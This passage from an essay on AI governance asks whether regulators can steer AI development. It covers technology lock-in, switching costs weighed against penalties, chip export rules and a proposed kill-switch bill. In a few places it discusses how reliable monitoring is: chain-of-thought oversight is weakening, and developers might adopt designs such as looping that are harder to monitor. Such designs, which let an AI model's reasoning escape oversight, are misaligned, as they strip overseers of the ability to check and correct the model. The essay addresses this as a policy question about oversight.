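Lock-in may also come from the commitments people make around a technology. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) attributes entrenchment to habit as well as money, because people get used to a technology and build social practices around it. Users can therefore be locked in to what a model does even while its methods stay easy to change. Most wouldn't notice if a developer replaced the model's attention design, but they would notice if it could no longer reason for an hour or write a whole program.

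Spending on data centres could create what Collingridge called a hedging circle. In his example, electricity planners expected demand to grow and built extra capacity. Consumers then used more because more was available, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Planners also feared a shortage more than a surplus, so further expansion always looked safer. AI companies could enter a similar circle if they build data centres for expected demand and then use the extra capacity to offer longer answers. The spending plans for 2026 don't prove that this has happened, because demand may have grown anyway.

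Rivalry is probably the strongest of these forces. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that he isn't recommending much faster research for the whole field. Companies can be stuck on a course that their own leaders wouldn't choose collectively, just as users can be stuck with a product when they gain nothing by switching alone.

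Collingridge's worry that rivals stop exploring alternatives applies only partly to AI. Developers use many kinds of attention mechanism, which shows that they still explore alternatives, but in pursuit of much the same goal.

### What cheap switching is still worth

These objections defeat the claim that flexibility is enough for steering. They don't make flexibility worthless. Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty P on a method that gives its user a commercial advantage A over a safer one. If switching costs C, the developer will switch when

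P > A + C.

Suppose A is $100 million. If C is $5 million, any penalty above $105 million is enough. If C is $1 billion, the penalty has to exceed $1.1 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $900 million for a company with $30 billion in turnover, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. The dollar figures are invented, and the fine applies only to breaches of existing duties, but the example shows that developers' flexibility helps the public by making a change of course affordable once someone else supplies the incentive. A rule that binds every competitor also reduces A, because a company that complies no longer loses customers to one that doesn't.

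Society would have few companies to persuade, because only a handful train the most capable models, and nearly all of them depend on a small number of chip makers. US export rules have affected one Chinese architecture, because DeepSeek designed V3's routing around the slower chips it could buy. But the US government hadn't asked for that design, and DeepSeek dropped it in its next base model. So chip rules can affect a model's design, but they are a clumsy way to steer it.

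Concentration also makes it easier for the wrong people to take control. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects states to increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, and fears that intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees will end up controlling it. Government control isn't the same as control by society at large. The power to stop a model doesn't amount to steering either. American lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Such a switch could be vital in an emergency, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a better design beforehand.

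The parts of the technology that haven't changed may be more useful to regulators. A developer can avoid a rule about one kind of attention by adopting another. A rule about large clusters of accelerators is much harder to avoid, because every leading model needs them. The weights of today's leading models also stay fixed while people use them, so a test before release is run on the same network that users will get. That will no longer be true if developers adopt continual learning. Regulators should therefore ask how long a feature is likely to last before they base a rule on it. The chain of thought once looked dependable for oversight, but it is already becoming less reliable.

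Regulators also need to be ready before the next change arrives. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build their capacity now, because doing so takes so long that it may be too late if they wait for the uncertainty to clear. Reinforcement learning for reasoning spread in less time than most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would need to take effect. Skilled evaluators and the legal power to inspect models would be useful whatever method comes next, whereas a detailed rule about one method could be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

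Pachocki has asked for this kind of help. He doesn't think any laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wants mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. His request suggests that at least one leading developer thinks steering is possible but doesn't expect companies to do enough on their own.

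### What evidence would settle the question?

Another rapid change that makes models cheaper or more capable would be weak evidence that society can steer, because companies already have reasons to make such changes. The optimistic argument would be stronger if a law, a regulator or a shared standard led several developers to reject a method that had performed better in tests, and they kept to that decision through their next base models. Daniel Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on such a standard for monitorability, with precise technical specifications. An agreement without those specifications would be hard to check.

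If developers adopted a design they knew was harder to monitor, despite formal objections from outside, that would be evidence that society cannot steer. The evidence would be stronger if one company kept a limit until a rival abandoned it, and then abandoned it too. 吕 reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been discussing techniques similar to looping, so such a case could arise soon.

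OpenAI has promised to share more about Astra's architecture. If the details show that more passes improved the model and OpenAI rejected them to keep the model's reasoning readable, we would know that the company gave up performance for safety, but the decision would still have been its own. To show that society can steer early in development, an outside body would have to change a design like this one at that stage, when Redwood Research notes that stopping is easiest.
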